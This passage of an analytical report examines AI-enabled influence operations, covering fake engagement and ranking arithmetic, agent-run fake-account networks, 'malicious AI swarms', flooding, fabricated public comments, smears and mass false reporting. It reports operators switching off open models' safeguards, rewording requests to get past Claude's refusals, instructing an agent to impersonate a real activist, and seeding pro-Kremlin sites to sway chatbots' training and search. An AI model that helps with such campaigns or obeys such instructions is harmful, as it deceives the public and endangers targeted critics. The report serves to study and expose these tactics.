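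Operators can also deceive editors into publishing their articles, which then gain the outlet's reputation and audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) describes an Iranian campaign that planted articles by fake journalists and a Russian one that set up a sham think tank. According to the news site The Record, the Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets.

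### What AI changed

Meta found some form of generative AI in every covert network it described in August 2026, which it calls a meaningful shift from even a year earlier. Some networks used AI only for profile photographs, while others used it to produce most of their text, images and video. The finding therefore does not show that AI runs most of the campaigns.

Language models most clearly save campaigns money on writing. A 2022 study cited by the University of Cambridge found that ten euros bought about 90,000 fake views of a typical post but only 200 fake comments. Comments presumably cost more in part because somebody had to write them. A language model can write them for almost nothing, in many languages, and make each one refer to the post above it. Readers can therefore no longer rely on spotting the same sentence under many names to detect a campaign.

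AI can help a campaign produce more text without making it worse. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, while a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, also accepts that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns' output, although she regards the campaigns' influence on public opinion as an open question.

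Operators also use AI for some of their administrative and technical work. The Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had Claude draw up employment contracts that demanded political loyalty, write a dismissal procedure and recommend which staff to keep. In Malaysia, the operators used Claude to program the dashboards that controlled their fake accounts. Claude refused some of their requests, and they negotiated milder wording to continue.

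Campaigns still struggle to get an audience. Anthropic found the widest real reach where state broadcasters carried the material on radio and television. Generating more text cannot replace that distribution.

### Networks that agents run

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), published in The New York Times in September, reported that AI agents had begun to run entire campaigns. American officials and security researchers told the newspaper that groups in Iran, China and Israel had downloaded Chinese open-source models, which anyone can copy and modify, and used them to build hundreds of agents. The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts and coordinated the messages. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally make a model refuse such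 work.

The Iranian campaign's accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities. Frenkel and colleagues write that these accounts tagged journalists and politicians in comments that spread memes and criticism of the Republican Party, and that nearly 80,000 people followed them in the first half of the year. Their sources traced the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to governments and two Israeli ones to private companies. Much of this comes from anonymous sources, who also described the campaigns as crude.

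One of the companies, IntelEye, disputes the account. Former employees of NSO Group, a spyware company that the United States has blacklisted, founded it in Tel Aviv in 2023. An American security official said its AI agents had created thousands of accounts, replied to discussions of Israel's approaching election, and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) reports co-founder Maor Sellek's reply that IntelEye "does not operate influence campaigns" and had been doing defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. He said the company bought 10,000 accounts, only about 1,000 of which worked, and let the agents use them to leave comments that would boost engagement.

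Posting on both sides is consistent with a test, though an operator who only wanted to inflame the argument might do the same. Whatever the purpose, the comments appeared under real posts before a real election, and readers could not have known that they were part of an experiment. If only one account in ten works, each working account costs ten times the advertised price. Sellek added that the comments hadn't attracted much engagement, which, if true, counts against the idea that false voices automatically become popular.

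Anthropic and OpenAI can ban an operator who uses their systems, but nobody can cut off an open model that runs on the operator's own machines, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Frenkel and colleagues.

### Five features of a swarm

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, wrote in *Science* that agents could go well beyond such campaigns. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five features:

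1. The agents keep lasting identities and memories.
2. They work towards shared aims while varying their tone and content.
3. They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to what people say.
4. They need very little human oversight.
5. They can operate across several platforms.

An older botnet might have a thousand accounts repost one slogan on a schedule. In a swarm of AI agents, one agent could spend months as a regular in a gardening group while another argued about football, and both could raise the same complaint about the electoral commission when their audiences seemed likely to welcome it.

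Some of the evidence in the *Science* paper describes what has already happened. Language models have shifted people's deep-seated beliefs in laboratory studies, and people have rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by humans. Political campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States in 2024 featured deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made imitations of real people. The rest is prediction, in which one operator "could" run thousands of personas and a swarm "may" conduct millions of small trials to see which version of a message gets the best response. Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms to democracy as conditional and say their severity depends partly on platform design and business incentives. They also propose safeguards, such as continuous monitoring for unusual coordination.

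The campaigns the Times described had at least two of the five features, since the agents worked across several platforms and needed little supervision. The agents also coordinated their messages, though the report doesn't show how much those messages varied. It gives no sign that the agents remembered earlier conversations or changed tactics when people responded. Meta wrote in August 2026 that it had not yet seen attackers use agents extensively at scale. In October, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first, with people supplying strategy, local knowledge and credibility, and software supplying volume, translation and variety.

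### How false likes become real views

Suppose a platform tries out a new post on 1,000 people and 20 of them like it, a like rate of 2%. Then 200 fake accounts view and like it. The post now has 220 likes from 1,200 views, a rate of 18.3%, so it looks about nine times as appealing, although no real person has changed their mind.

Suppose also that the platform shows any post with a rate above 5% to another 10,000 people. The fake likes have then produced 10,000 real views. If these readers like the post at the same 2% rate as the original audience, they add 200 likes, for a total of 420 likes from 11,200 views. The rate falls to 3.75%, so the promotion ends.

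A slightly more attractive post does much better. If 4.5% of real people like it, it narrowly fails the 5% test without help. With the 200 fake accounts, it starts at 245 likes from 1,200 views and stays above 5% until it has received four extra batches of 10,000 real views, or 40,000 in total. In this example, false likes can't keep a dull post going for long, but they can spread a post much further if it was already close to passing the test. The difference would be larger still if real readers were more willing to like posts that already looked popular.

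Real ranking systems are more complicated and mostly harder to manipulate. They usually predict how a particular reader will react, based on what that person and similar people have done before. If two hundred accounts mainly like each other's posts, their likes are weak evidence of what a retired teacher in Lyon wants to read, so they may not put a post in her feed.

Platforms also use more than likes to rank posts. The ranking code that Twitter published in 2023 multiplied the predicted chance of each reaction by a weight and added up the results. The weight was 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and minus 369 for a report to the moderators. A one in 1,000 chance of a reply therefore raised a post's score more than a one in 50 chance of a like. X has since rebuilt its system, but weights like these help explain why a campaign would automate comments and how a few reports can offset a lot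 of artificial engagement.

Finally, platforms try to ignore suspicious accounts. In the original example, if the platform recognised 150 of the 200 fake accounts and discarded their views and likes, the post would still have 70 likes from 1,050 views, a rate of 6.7%, which is enough to win the extra 10,000 views. A campaign can therefore succeed even when a filter catches three-quarters of its fake accounts, though the result depends heavily on the platform's threshold.

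### Manufactured trends

Campaigns can also target lists of trending topics. These lists generally favour subjects that people have suddenly started to mention more than usual, so a campaign can have most effect on a subject that few people are discussing. If a phrase normally appears in 50 posts an hour, 500 fake accounts that each post it once in an hour will raise the total to 550, eleven times the usual number. The same 500 posts would add only half a percent to a subject that gets 100,000 an hour. Once a phrase is on the list, people may click on it to find out what has happened, and journalists may write about it.

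*Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2021) identified more than 19,000 fake trends on Twitter, promoted by over 108,000 accounts. These made up at least a fifth of the top ten global trends in the study's data. The study shows what simple automation could achieve before X changed ownership and AI agents became widespread, but not how easy it is to fake a trend now.

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, tested whether AI agents could promote a hashtag without human direction. They built a small imitation of Twitter with 50 agents. Ten campaign agents had instructions to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag that no other agent knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real people who had tweeted about the 2020 American election. Half of these simulated users sympathised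 with the campaign.

In one version, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were, and the most organised version added regular strategy discussions. Knowing their teammates raised the share of their reposts that went to each other from 82% to 96%, and the discussions did not raise it further. The hashtag appeared in 42% of original posts when the agents knew only their goal, 47% when they knew their teammates and 54% when they also held discussions. More than 80% of the sympathetic users adopted the hashtag after seeing only ten campaign posts, while opponents needed to see substantially more.

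Better organisation also increased reposts by ordinary users from 0.75 to 1.19 per post, but didn't bring more comments or a more varied audience. The experiment is good evidence that agents can work out how to support each other without a script, but weaker evidence about how people would react, because language models played the public too. A fifth of the simulated users also worked for the campaign, a far larger share than any operator could manage on a large platform.

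### Writing for chatbots

A campaign can also try to reach people through the chatbots they use. A chatbot may pick up a false claim from web pages in its training data or from a web search it runs while answering a question. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues use the term "LLM grooming" for planting text to influence the training of language models. Their example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that duplicate articles across hundreds of domains. The sites are awkward to use and attract few human visitors, so they are probably meant for the programs that collect text for AI companies.

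That is evidence of what the operators want, but two tests in 2025 gave very different impressions of whether they were getting it. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues questioned four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site.

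The results differ partly because the questions did. NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network had promoted, and some of its prompts were leading or imitated a person who wanted to spread propaganda, so its result is closer to a worst case. Alyukov and colleagues found that the chatbots mostly cited the network on narrow subjects that reputable outlets had barely covered, which they attributed to the shortage of good sources rather than successful grooming. Companies have since replaced the chatbots in both tests, so neither percentage describes current systems.

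Neither test shows that the network altered a model through its training, because a chatbot that searches the web could have found the sites that day and given the same answers. The difference affects what developers can do. Meta says it filters material from known influence operations out of its training data, but that won't help when a chatbot searches for an obscure rumour and finds only pages by the people who started it.

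## Drowning out a view

A campaign with hundreds of working accounts can try to keep people from hearing the other side without having to win the argument. The main method is flooding, which means burying a message under other material. Football scores and holiday greetings take up as much room as rebuttals, so the material need not contradict the message or even mention it.

### Fifty places on a page

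Residents protesting against a plan to demolish their neighbourhood might share news under one hashtag, where a search shows the 50 newest posts. If real users write 100 posts an hour, the page covers the last half hour. If a campaign adds 1,900 posts an hour, only 100 of every 2,000 posts are genuine, so the page shows 2.5 genuine posts on average. Each resident's post stays on the page for 90 seconds instead of 30 minutes. If real and fake posts arrive in random order, about one visitor in thirteen sees no genuine posts.

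If the 1,900 posts came from 1,900 other residents who wanted the demolition to go ahead, instead of from a single operator, they would still take 95% of the page and leave the protesters 2.5 places. But real opponents would have outnumbered the protesters. Each opponent would have as good a claim to a place on the page as any protester, and a visitor would learn something true about the city.

The protesters are equally hard to find in both cases, partly because the page shows only the newest posts, which makes any small group hard to find on a busy day. Flooding also doesn't strictly require deception. An openly labelled bot that posted 1,900 weather reports an hour under the hashtag would still bury the protest, though the platform could easily remove the bot.

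The example also makes the campaign look more effective than it would usually be, because most people don't read social media through a list sorted only by time. A woman who follows ten of the protesters may see their posts in her feed even if the search page is flooded. Flooding therefore mainly affects people who don't yet know whom to follow, such as a curious neighbour or a reporter from another city.

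Filtering helps too, but the filter has to be very good. If it removes 90% of the campaign's posts, 190 fake posts an hour remain alongside the 100 real ones, and about 17 of the 50 places go to real users. To give real users half the page, the filter would have to remove almost 95% of the campaign's posts.

Ranking could do more. If the page favours posts that long-established accounts have liked, most of the campaign's posts will rank low unless the operator can also fake convincing likes. But a post from a bystander who joined yesterday and has just filmed the bulldozers may rank low too.

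*Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship* (2012), by Kurt Thomas, Chris Grier and Vern Paxson, describes an attack on Twitter in December 2011, when Russians were arguing about the results of a parliamentary election. An attacker used 25,860 fraudulent accounts to send 440,793 tweets into the political conversation. The accounts came from the same market that supplied ordinary spammers. The researchers could not identify the attacker. They found that ranking search results by relevance, rather than simply listing the newest tweets, reduced the effect on people looking for election news. A filter that looks for repeated text would catch less now that language models can vary the wording.

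### Censorship by distraction

In her book *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts distinguishes three methods of censorship: fear, friction and flooding. Fear means that people keep quiet, or avoid looking for information, because they expect punishment. Friction means that information takes more time, money or effort to reach, as when a government blocks a website that people can still open with special software. Flooding also takes up readers' time, but by adding material. *Why Botter* (Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues, 2022) draws on this account to explain why a government might increase the supply of news to hide some of it.

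Friction and flooding won't stop a determined dissident, but they can deter everyone else, because few people will spend half an hour looking for something that only mildly interests them. They are also less likely than an arrest to anger people or draw attention to the forbidden subject.

The best evidence that a government has deliberately drowned out a view comes from emails that an anonymous blogger published in December 2014. They were leaked from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a Chinese district of about 468,000 people. Workers had sent the office copies of social media posts they had written on its behalf. King, Pan and Roberts extracted 43,757 of these posts for *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017). Chinese internet users call the writers the "50c party", after a rumour that they earn 50 Chinese cents for each post.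 In Zhanggong the writers were nearly all government employees, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone paid them by the post or that they used bots.

King and colleagues read a random sample of 200 leaked 50c party posts and found no arguments with anybody and no taunting of foreign countries. They estimated that about 80% of the full set was "cheerleading", such as patriotic slogans, expressions of gratitude and praise for revolutionary martyrs. Most journalists and academics had believed that the 50c party argued with the government's critics.

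The workers might have reported only their most wholesome posts to the office. To check, the researchers collected 167,977 posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, from 498 accounts that appeared in the leak. Cheerleading made up 51% of these, and arguments only 6%. Extending their methods to the rest of the country, they estimated that the government was fabricating about 448 million posts a year.

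That is about 1.2 million posts a day. They would be easy to miss if spread evenly across the Chinese internet, but in Zhanggong they came in bursts. On the day of deadly riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the district office circulated an email about the violence at 5.30pm. By 8pm it was reporting to the city government that it had created hundreds of posts about topics such as local economic development and the "China Dream", a slogan of President Xi Jinping. Another burst, of 3,500 posts, followed an explosion at a railway station in Urumqi, also in Xinjiang.

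The emails identify the agencies responsible in Zhanggong. For other districts, King and colleagues had to infer who was responsible from accounts that behaved in similar ways. An editorial in a state-owned newspaper, responding to an early version of their work, appeared to confirm that the operation existed.

The purpose of the posts is less certain. The largest burst, of more than 18,000 posts, praised veterans and martyrs around Qingming, the festival when Chinese families tend their ancestors' graves. A propaganda office might well publish such material at Qingming without meaning to distract anyone. King and colleagues reply that the festival has often been a focus for protest, and that the emails told workers to "actively guide public opinion during emergency events". Distraction is therefore a good explanation for the bursts after riots and explosions, but it may not explain every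 burst.

The study did not measure whether the distraction worked. Of the posts that the researchers could trace to a particular site, 53% were comments on government websites, and people looking for news of a riot would probably have looked elsewhere.

### Bots on Russian Twitter

Stukal and colleagues looked for flooding in Russia by examining when pro-government bots became more active. They collected about 32 million Russian-language tweets about politics from 2015 to 2018 and identified 1,516 bots they were confident supported the government. They then compared ordinary days with days when a street protest drew at least 1,000 people, and with the 24 days when 15 opposition and independent media accounts together tweeted at least five times as much as usual.

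On those 24 days, each bot posted about one extra tweet on average, and the bots retweeted a wider range of accounts. An attempt to fill people's feeds with unrelated news would produce this wider range. Street protests produced the same changes on a smaller scale. The bots also tweeted more about Vladimir Putin when the opposition was active online, but less about him during street protests. They barely increased their tweets about the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, so attacking him does not seem to have been the main response.

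One extra tweet per bot comes to about 1,500 a day. The whole collection averages about 22,000 tweets a day, so the bots would have added roughly 7% to an average day's conversation and less to a busy one, far below the 95% in the hashtag example. Stukal and colleagues treat their figure as a minimum, because their method misses sophisticated bots and other estimates put the number of pro-government bots at around 30,000 over a similar period. Even so, their evidence that the bots reacted to the opposition is stronger than their evidence that anyone lost sight of it.

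They also decline to say who ran the bots. The government is an obvious suspect, but Russian politicians and businesspeople may pay for bots to show their loyalty, and regional officials may use them to make their social media work look successful. If so, some of the flooding may have been meant to impress the Kremlin more than to mislead the public. Only 27% of the bots active in Russian political discussions were pro-government, while 24% seemed friendly to its opponents.

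### When speech is cheap

The legal scholar Wu (2018), in *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?*, argues that American free-speech law is poorly equipped to deal with these tactics. The courts developed that law after the First World War, when the government had imprisoned people for opposing the war. According to Wu, they assumed that few people would go to the trouble of speaking publicly, that listeners had time to hear those who did, and that the main danger was a government punishing speakers. Speaking publicly now takes little effort, so listeners' attention is scarce. A government can therefore keep its critics from being heard by using up that attention, without stopping them from publishing.

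Wu points out that the wartime government had also run a propaganda agency with more than 150,000 staff. Judges later objected to the prosecutions but not to the propaganda, although he thinks the propaganda probably had more influence on what people said. The First Amendment still restrains only the state, so a dissident can't use it against a private firm that floods a hashtag. If the government writes the posts, courts are likely to treat them as its own speech, which it may publish as it likes.

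Rebecca Tushnet, in a reply published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, agrees that the legal tools that protected newspapers in the 1960s can't deal with flooding. Another reply on the institute's site objects to the word "obsolete" in Wu's title, arguing that Wu's problems seem so important only because the First Amendment has dealt so well with the older ones. That is a fair correction to the title, but it doesn't give the law a way to deal with flooding.

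Wu has less support for his claim that flooding "can be just as effective as more traditional forms of censorship". His main evidence is the number of posts the Chinese government produces, which measures effort rather than effectiveness. The government also blocks foreign sites and deletes posts that might lead to protests, so it evidently doesn't consider flooding a complete substitute for these methods.

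### Comments addressed to officials

In a public consultation, volume can influence a decision without changing what the public sees or believes. American federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. Marcum and Paine, former officials who had to read such comments, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the law doesn't require agencies to consider how many they receive. An agency is supposed to answer the arguments, so a million copies of one letter should count for little more than one. But journalists report the totals, and politicians notice them.

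The largest known fraud of this kind concerned net neutrality, the principle that internet providers shouldn't block or slow particular websites. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules and received more than 22 million comments. By comparison, Marcum and Paine counted 19.77 million published comments across all 62,432 rulemaking dockets on regulations.gov, the website most federal agencies share.

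New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments sent to the FCC were fake (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, 2021). A broadband industry group had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of them, at about 49 cents each. The group wrote in internal documents that it aimed to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The marketing companies it hired put real people's names and addresses on the comments without their consent. One company copied personal details that hackers had stolen and posted online. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, so she concluded that they hadn't broken New York law. Three of the marketing companies agreed to pay $4.4 million.

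The other side had even more fake comments. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million in favour of net neutrality, and investigators couldn't trace another group of more than 1.6 million. The fake comments on the two sides roughly cancelled out as a count of opinion, but they left some four million genuine comments as less than a fifth of the total. One official would need about 176 working years to read every comment at one minute each. The FCC had proposed the repeal before the comments arrived and went ahead with it, so it is hard to argue that the fake comments caused it.

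SecureWorld quotes the attorney general's findings that the same marketing companies also generated more than a million fake comments for other proposed rules, as well as 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions to officials.

Software can easily group identical letters, so a traditional form-letter campaign takes little effort to process. AI can word each letter differently, which prevents this simple grouping, though officials can also use AI to sort comments. Firms now sell this kind of personalised writing to advocacy groups, and one of them was involved in a close vote in Southern California.

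In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people, considered rules to encourage a switch from gas heaters to electric ones. The agency expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 early deaths. It received more than 20,000 comments opposing them, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. The comments had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", on behalf of a public affairs consultant. The clients of the consultant's lobbying firm include the parent company of the local gas utility.

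Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a February 2026 Los Angeles Times investigation, makes the case sound simpler than it is. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign. He told a trade magazine that the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region. If so, 20,000 real replies would be a response rate of about 4%.

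Some of the comments look suspicious. One thanked the agency's chief executive for opposing a rule that his staff had written. When the agency contacted 172 of the supposed authors, five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the letters. Those three replies show that something went wrong, but five replies are too few to establish whether most of the 20,000 comments were fake. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share of fakes could be from about 15% to 95%.

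It is also unclear how much the comments influenced the board. The consultant said CiviClick had "made the ultimate difference", but he had a reputation to promote. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the board adopted them. But two members changing sides would have reversed the result, so even a small influence could have mattered. Supporters of the rules spoke at the meeting and held up signs. Any harm the comments did probably came more from exaggerating the opposition than from drowning out supporters.

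Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline, then learned that the constituents named on them hadn't sent them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments against clean-air rules that had arrived through another firm, Speak4. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that the group fighting those rules claimed victory after regulators recommended a delay. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that officials in several parts of the country have received many seemingly fake comments against renewable energy. In most of these cases nobody has established whether AI wrote anything, but using a real person's name without permission is fraud either way.

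Until September 2026, one person could inflate a federal comment count with a single comment. The form on regulations.gov had a field for the number of people a comment represented, and the site added whatever number the sender entered, up to 999,999, to the count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on one proposal and saw its count rise from 310 to more than a million by the next day. News reports had already cited 500,000 comments on a controversial rule on federal grants, when the true number was about 164,000.

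### Measuring what people missed

These cases show that governments and companies try to use volume against their opponents. To establish that a campaign actually crowded out a view, researchers would need to know how many people saw the genuine posts before, during and after the flood. Counting the campaign's own posts isn't enough, because a platform may have shown them to almost nobody. Researchers would also need to estimate what people would have seen without the campaign. A simple comparison with the previous week won't provide that estimate, since a riot or an election changes how much everyone posts.

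During a suspected flood of posts about a protest, a platform could test whether the campaign is drowning out genuine posts. It could remove the campaign's posts from search results for a randomly chosen group of users and see whether they open more genuine posts than everyone else. It could also ask both groups later what they knew about the protest, since people who missed the posts may have heard the news from a friend or on the radio. For a public consultation, the test would be whether officials overlook substantive arguments in flooded proceedings that they normally answer in quiet ones.

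Existing methods mostly measure how well a campaign's own material spreads. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) counts the ordinary users who reposted something directly from a coordinated account, then divides by the most users that the same number of coordinated accounts could have reached from the best positions in the chain of reposts. In 49,331 chains from the 2019 British election, coordinated accounts had little influence. The researchers also simulated the spread of messages through the networks around known state campaigns. Those results varied widely, and some campaigns' accounts did as well as those at the centre of the network, or better.

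Neither a high score nor a low one would establish whether a campaign had crowded anyone out. A popular post may get people to read more, and 1,900 dull posts an hour can fill a search page even if nobody reposts them. The platforms' own records of what each user saw would settle the question, but neither King's team nor Stukal's had access to them.

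## Discrediting and silencing the people who hold a view

Protesters can still post when an operator floods a discussion, even if few people find what they write. An operator can also attack the protesters themselves by ruining their reputations, posing as them, frightening them or getting their accounts closed. The rest of the third premise is that such attacks can keep a view from being heard without changing anyone's mind about it.

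### Four ways to attack a speaker

A smear gives an audience a false reason to stop listening to someone. The operators of the Malaysian election platform invented intelligence dossiers about an opposition politician and several civil-society groups. According to Anthropic, Claude could find no support for the allegations and identified one dossier as material for political defamation. In the Central African Republic, the Russian-speaking operator forged gendarmerie and defence ministry documents and asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to accusations from unnamed sources.

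An operator whom Anthropic tied to officials of the United Arab Emirates compiled dossiers on UN special rapporteurs, the independent experts who investigate human rights abuses for the UN, after they had criticised the country's conduct in Sudan. Collecting damaging material about critics isn't always a smear, since a government may point out their mistakes under its own name. But this operator copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation to publish human rights reports, and wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council without mentioning the Emirates. In its summary, Anthropic describes the testimony as delivered in a live session, but in its account of the case it says it can't confirm that the testimony or the dossiers reached their audiences, so any harm to the rapporteurs is unproven.

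Impersonation exploits the trust that a real person has earned. The network linked to the People's Mojahedin, which opposes the Iranian government, told its AI agent in Persian that it was now the activist whose Telegram posts it had studied. The impersonation accounts sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. The operators also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran, sorting them by criteria such as city, political views and arrest history. Somebody who would never confide in a stranger might tell a friend her political views, and in Iran she could be imprisoned if they leaked. She would also have good reason to distrust the real activist's next message.

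Two hundred people using their own names can hound someone off a platform without deceiving anyone. Fake accounts make this easier and hide how few people are involved. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT for short insults to post at Li Ying. Li, known as Teacher Li, runs an X account that shares protest footage and censored news from China. The model refused to write personal attacks on him. Another group with apparent links to Chinese public security ordered comments in bulk, some of them meant to harass dissidents, and called its own accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform.

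Mass false reporting uses a platform's complaint system to silence people the system should protect. Anthropic found a China-based operator planning to use this tactic against Uyghur journalists abroad, particularly those at the Uyghur Post. In December 2021 Meta described a Vietnamese network that had filed hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of complaints against individual critics of the government. Some of its members set up fake accounts in a critic's name, then reported the real account as the impostor.

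Even a fairly careful complaint system can fail when attackers file many false complaints. If moderators wrongly uphold 1% of false complaints and judge each one separately, 300 false complaints have a 95% chance of producing at least one wrongful penalty. A platform can largely prevent this by reviewing each post once and ignoring duplicate complaints, but attackers can then report hundreds of different posts.

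### The spiral of silence

Attacks may also silence people who were never the target. Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German public opinion researcher, argued in *The Spiral of Silence* (1974) that people fear isolation, so they watch for signs of which opinions are gaining ground. Those who think they are outnumbered tend to keep quiet, which makes their side look even smaller and discourages others who agree with them.

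Suppose 100 people discuss a planned factory in a town forum, with 55 against it and 45 in favour. Of the opponents, 20 will speak whatever happens, 15 will speak only if at least 30% of the visible speakers agree with them, and 20 only if at least 40% do. At first all of them speak. An operator then adds 40 fake supporters, which cuts the opponents' share to 55 out of 140, or 39%. The 20 most cautious opponents fall silent, which cuts the share to 35 out of 120, or 29%, so the next 15 stop too. The remaining 20 opponents make up only 19% of the visible speakers, although most of the real people in the forum agree with them. If no one had fallen silent, opponents would still have made up 39%.

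Computer simulations can produce the same result on a larger scale. In *Are social bots a real threat?* (2019), Ross, Pilz and colleagues found that bots making up 2% to 4% of a simulated, polarised network could reverse which opinion seemed dominant in about two-thirds of cases. But the simulated people followed the theory by design, so the result doesn't show that real people would.

Surveys suggest that most people are much less sensitive to perceived support than the townspeople in the example. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. People who thought others agreed with them were more willing to speak, but the correlation was only about 0.1. Roughly, if half of a group felt supported and half did not, 55% of the supported half might speak up, compared with 45% of the other half. The effect was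 about the same online as offline, and strongest when people were talking to family, friends or neighbours, which is a disadvantage for an operator whose fake accounts are strangers to them.

For *Social Media and the "Spiral of Silence"* (2014), the Pew Research Center asked 1,801 American adults how willing they were to discuss Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance. In person, 86% were willing to, but only 42% of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about the subject on those sites. People who thought their Facebook contacts agreed with them were more willing to join a discussion there. Surveys like this can't establish that feeling outnumbered caused the silence, since people may avoid politics online because they find it tedious or worry about their employers. Many also rely on questions about imagined conversations, and people may act differently in real ones.

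### What happens to the targets

People under direct attack report stronger effects than people who merely feel outnumbered. For *The Chilling* (2021), a study for UNESCO, Posetti, Shabbir and colleagues surveyed 901 journalists in 125 countries. Of the women, 73% had experienced online violence, which included abuse and threats. In response, 30% said they censored themselves on social media and 20% said they withdrew from all online interaction. About 41% had experienced attacks they thought were part of organised disinformation campaigns.

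Those percentages don't apply to journalists in general, because those who had suffered abuse may have been more likely to take part. Victims also can't easily tell an organised campaign from a spontaneous pile-on. But the survey is good evidence that some journalists did withdraw, and they were in a position to know why.

For *No Escape* (2024), Citizen Lab researchers interviewed 85 women activists and journalists living in exile or the diaspora. Some described censoring themselves or cutting contacts after harassment, smears and threats that they linked to the governments of the countries they had left. Such interviews explain how people come to withdraw but can't measure how common withdrawal is.

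Silencing one critic doesn't necessarily silence the rest. In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (2020), Pan and Siegel compared Saudi Twitter users' posts before and after the government imprisoned well-known critics. The imprisoned critics became less critical after their release, but their followers kept criticising the ruling family. If these imprisonments didn't frighten the followers into silence, insults from fake accounts may not either, though harassment reaches people a state can't arrest.

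The evidence that these campaigns silence people is stronger for targets than for bystanders. A campaign that drives one local reporter offline may deprive a whole town of information, even if no other resident becomes more reluctant to speak.

### Real critics and false accusations

One of the simplest smears is to call a critic a foreign agent. The fake-news operation in Bangladesh accused the Awami League's opponents of this, including rival parties and student protest leaders. The operator who planned false complaints about Uyghur journalists also planned to discredit them as a foreign front. Governments, companies and ordinary users can make the same accusation sincerely, because some foreign agents do pose as local citizens. If they are wrong, they deny a genuine speaker a hearing in the name of protecting debate.

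The American dispute over AI data centres shows how a small real operation can lend support to a much bigger accusation. In May 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that local opposition to new sites was "not organic" and that foreign money was behind some of it. Brumfiel (2026), in *The theory taking the rich by storm*, reported for NPR that wealthy technology investors were making similar claims without much evidence. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who was investing in a giant data centre in Utah, named two organisations there as "cells" working for China and said his staff had traced them through internet addresses.

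Both organisations denied it. One was a consultancy that had posted about the project but said it wasn't leading the opposition. The other, Alliance for a Better Utah, had revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, much the same as in previous years, according to tax documents that Brumfiel checked. O'Leary had claimed that millions of dollars were coming from the Chinese Communist Party. He didn't respond to NPR's requests for comment.

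Polls differ on how many Americans oppose data centres, but all of them show far more opposition than bots could account for. Gallup found that 71% opposed having one built in their area. A Harvard and MIT poll, reported in Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*, found 32% opposed and 40% in favour. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reported that 61% of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July were opposed, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. Ben Green of the University of Michigan told Fortune (2026) that anyone who doubted the anger was real should attend a town hall or city council meeting.

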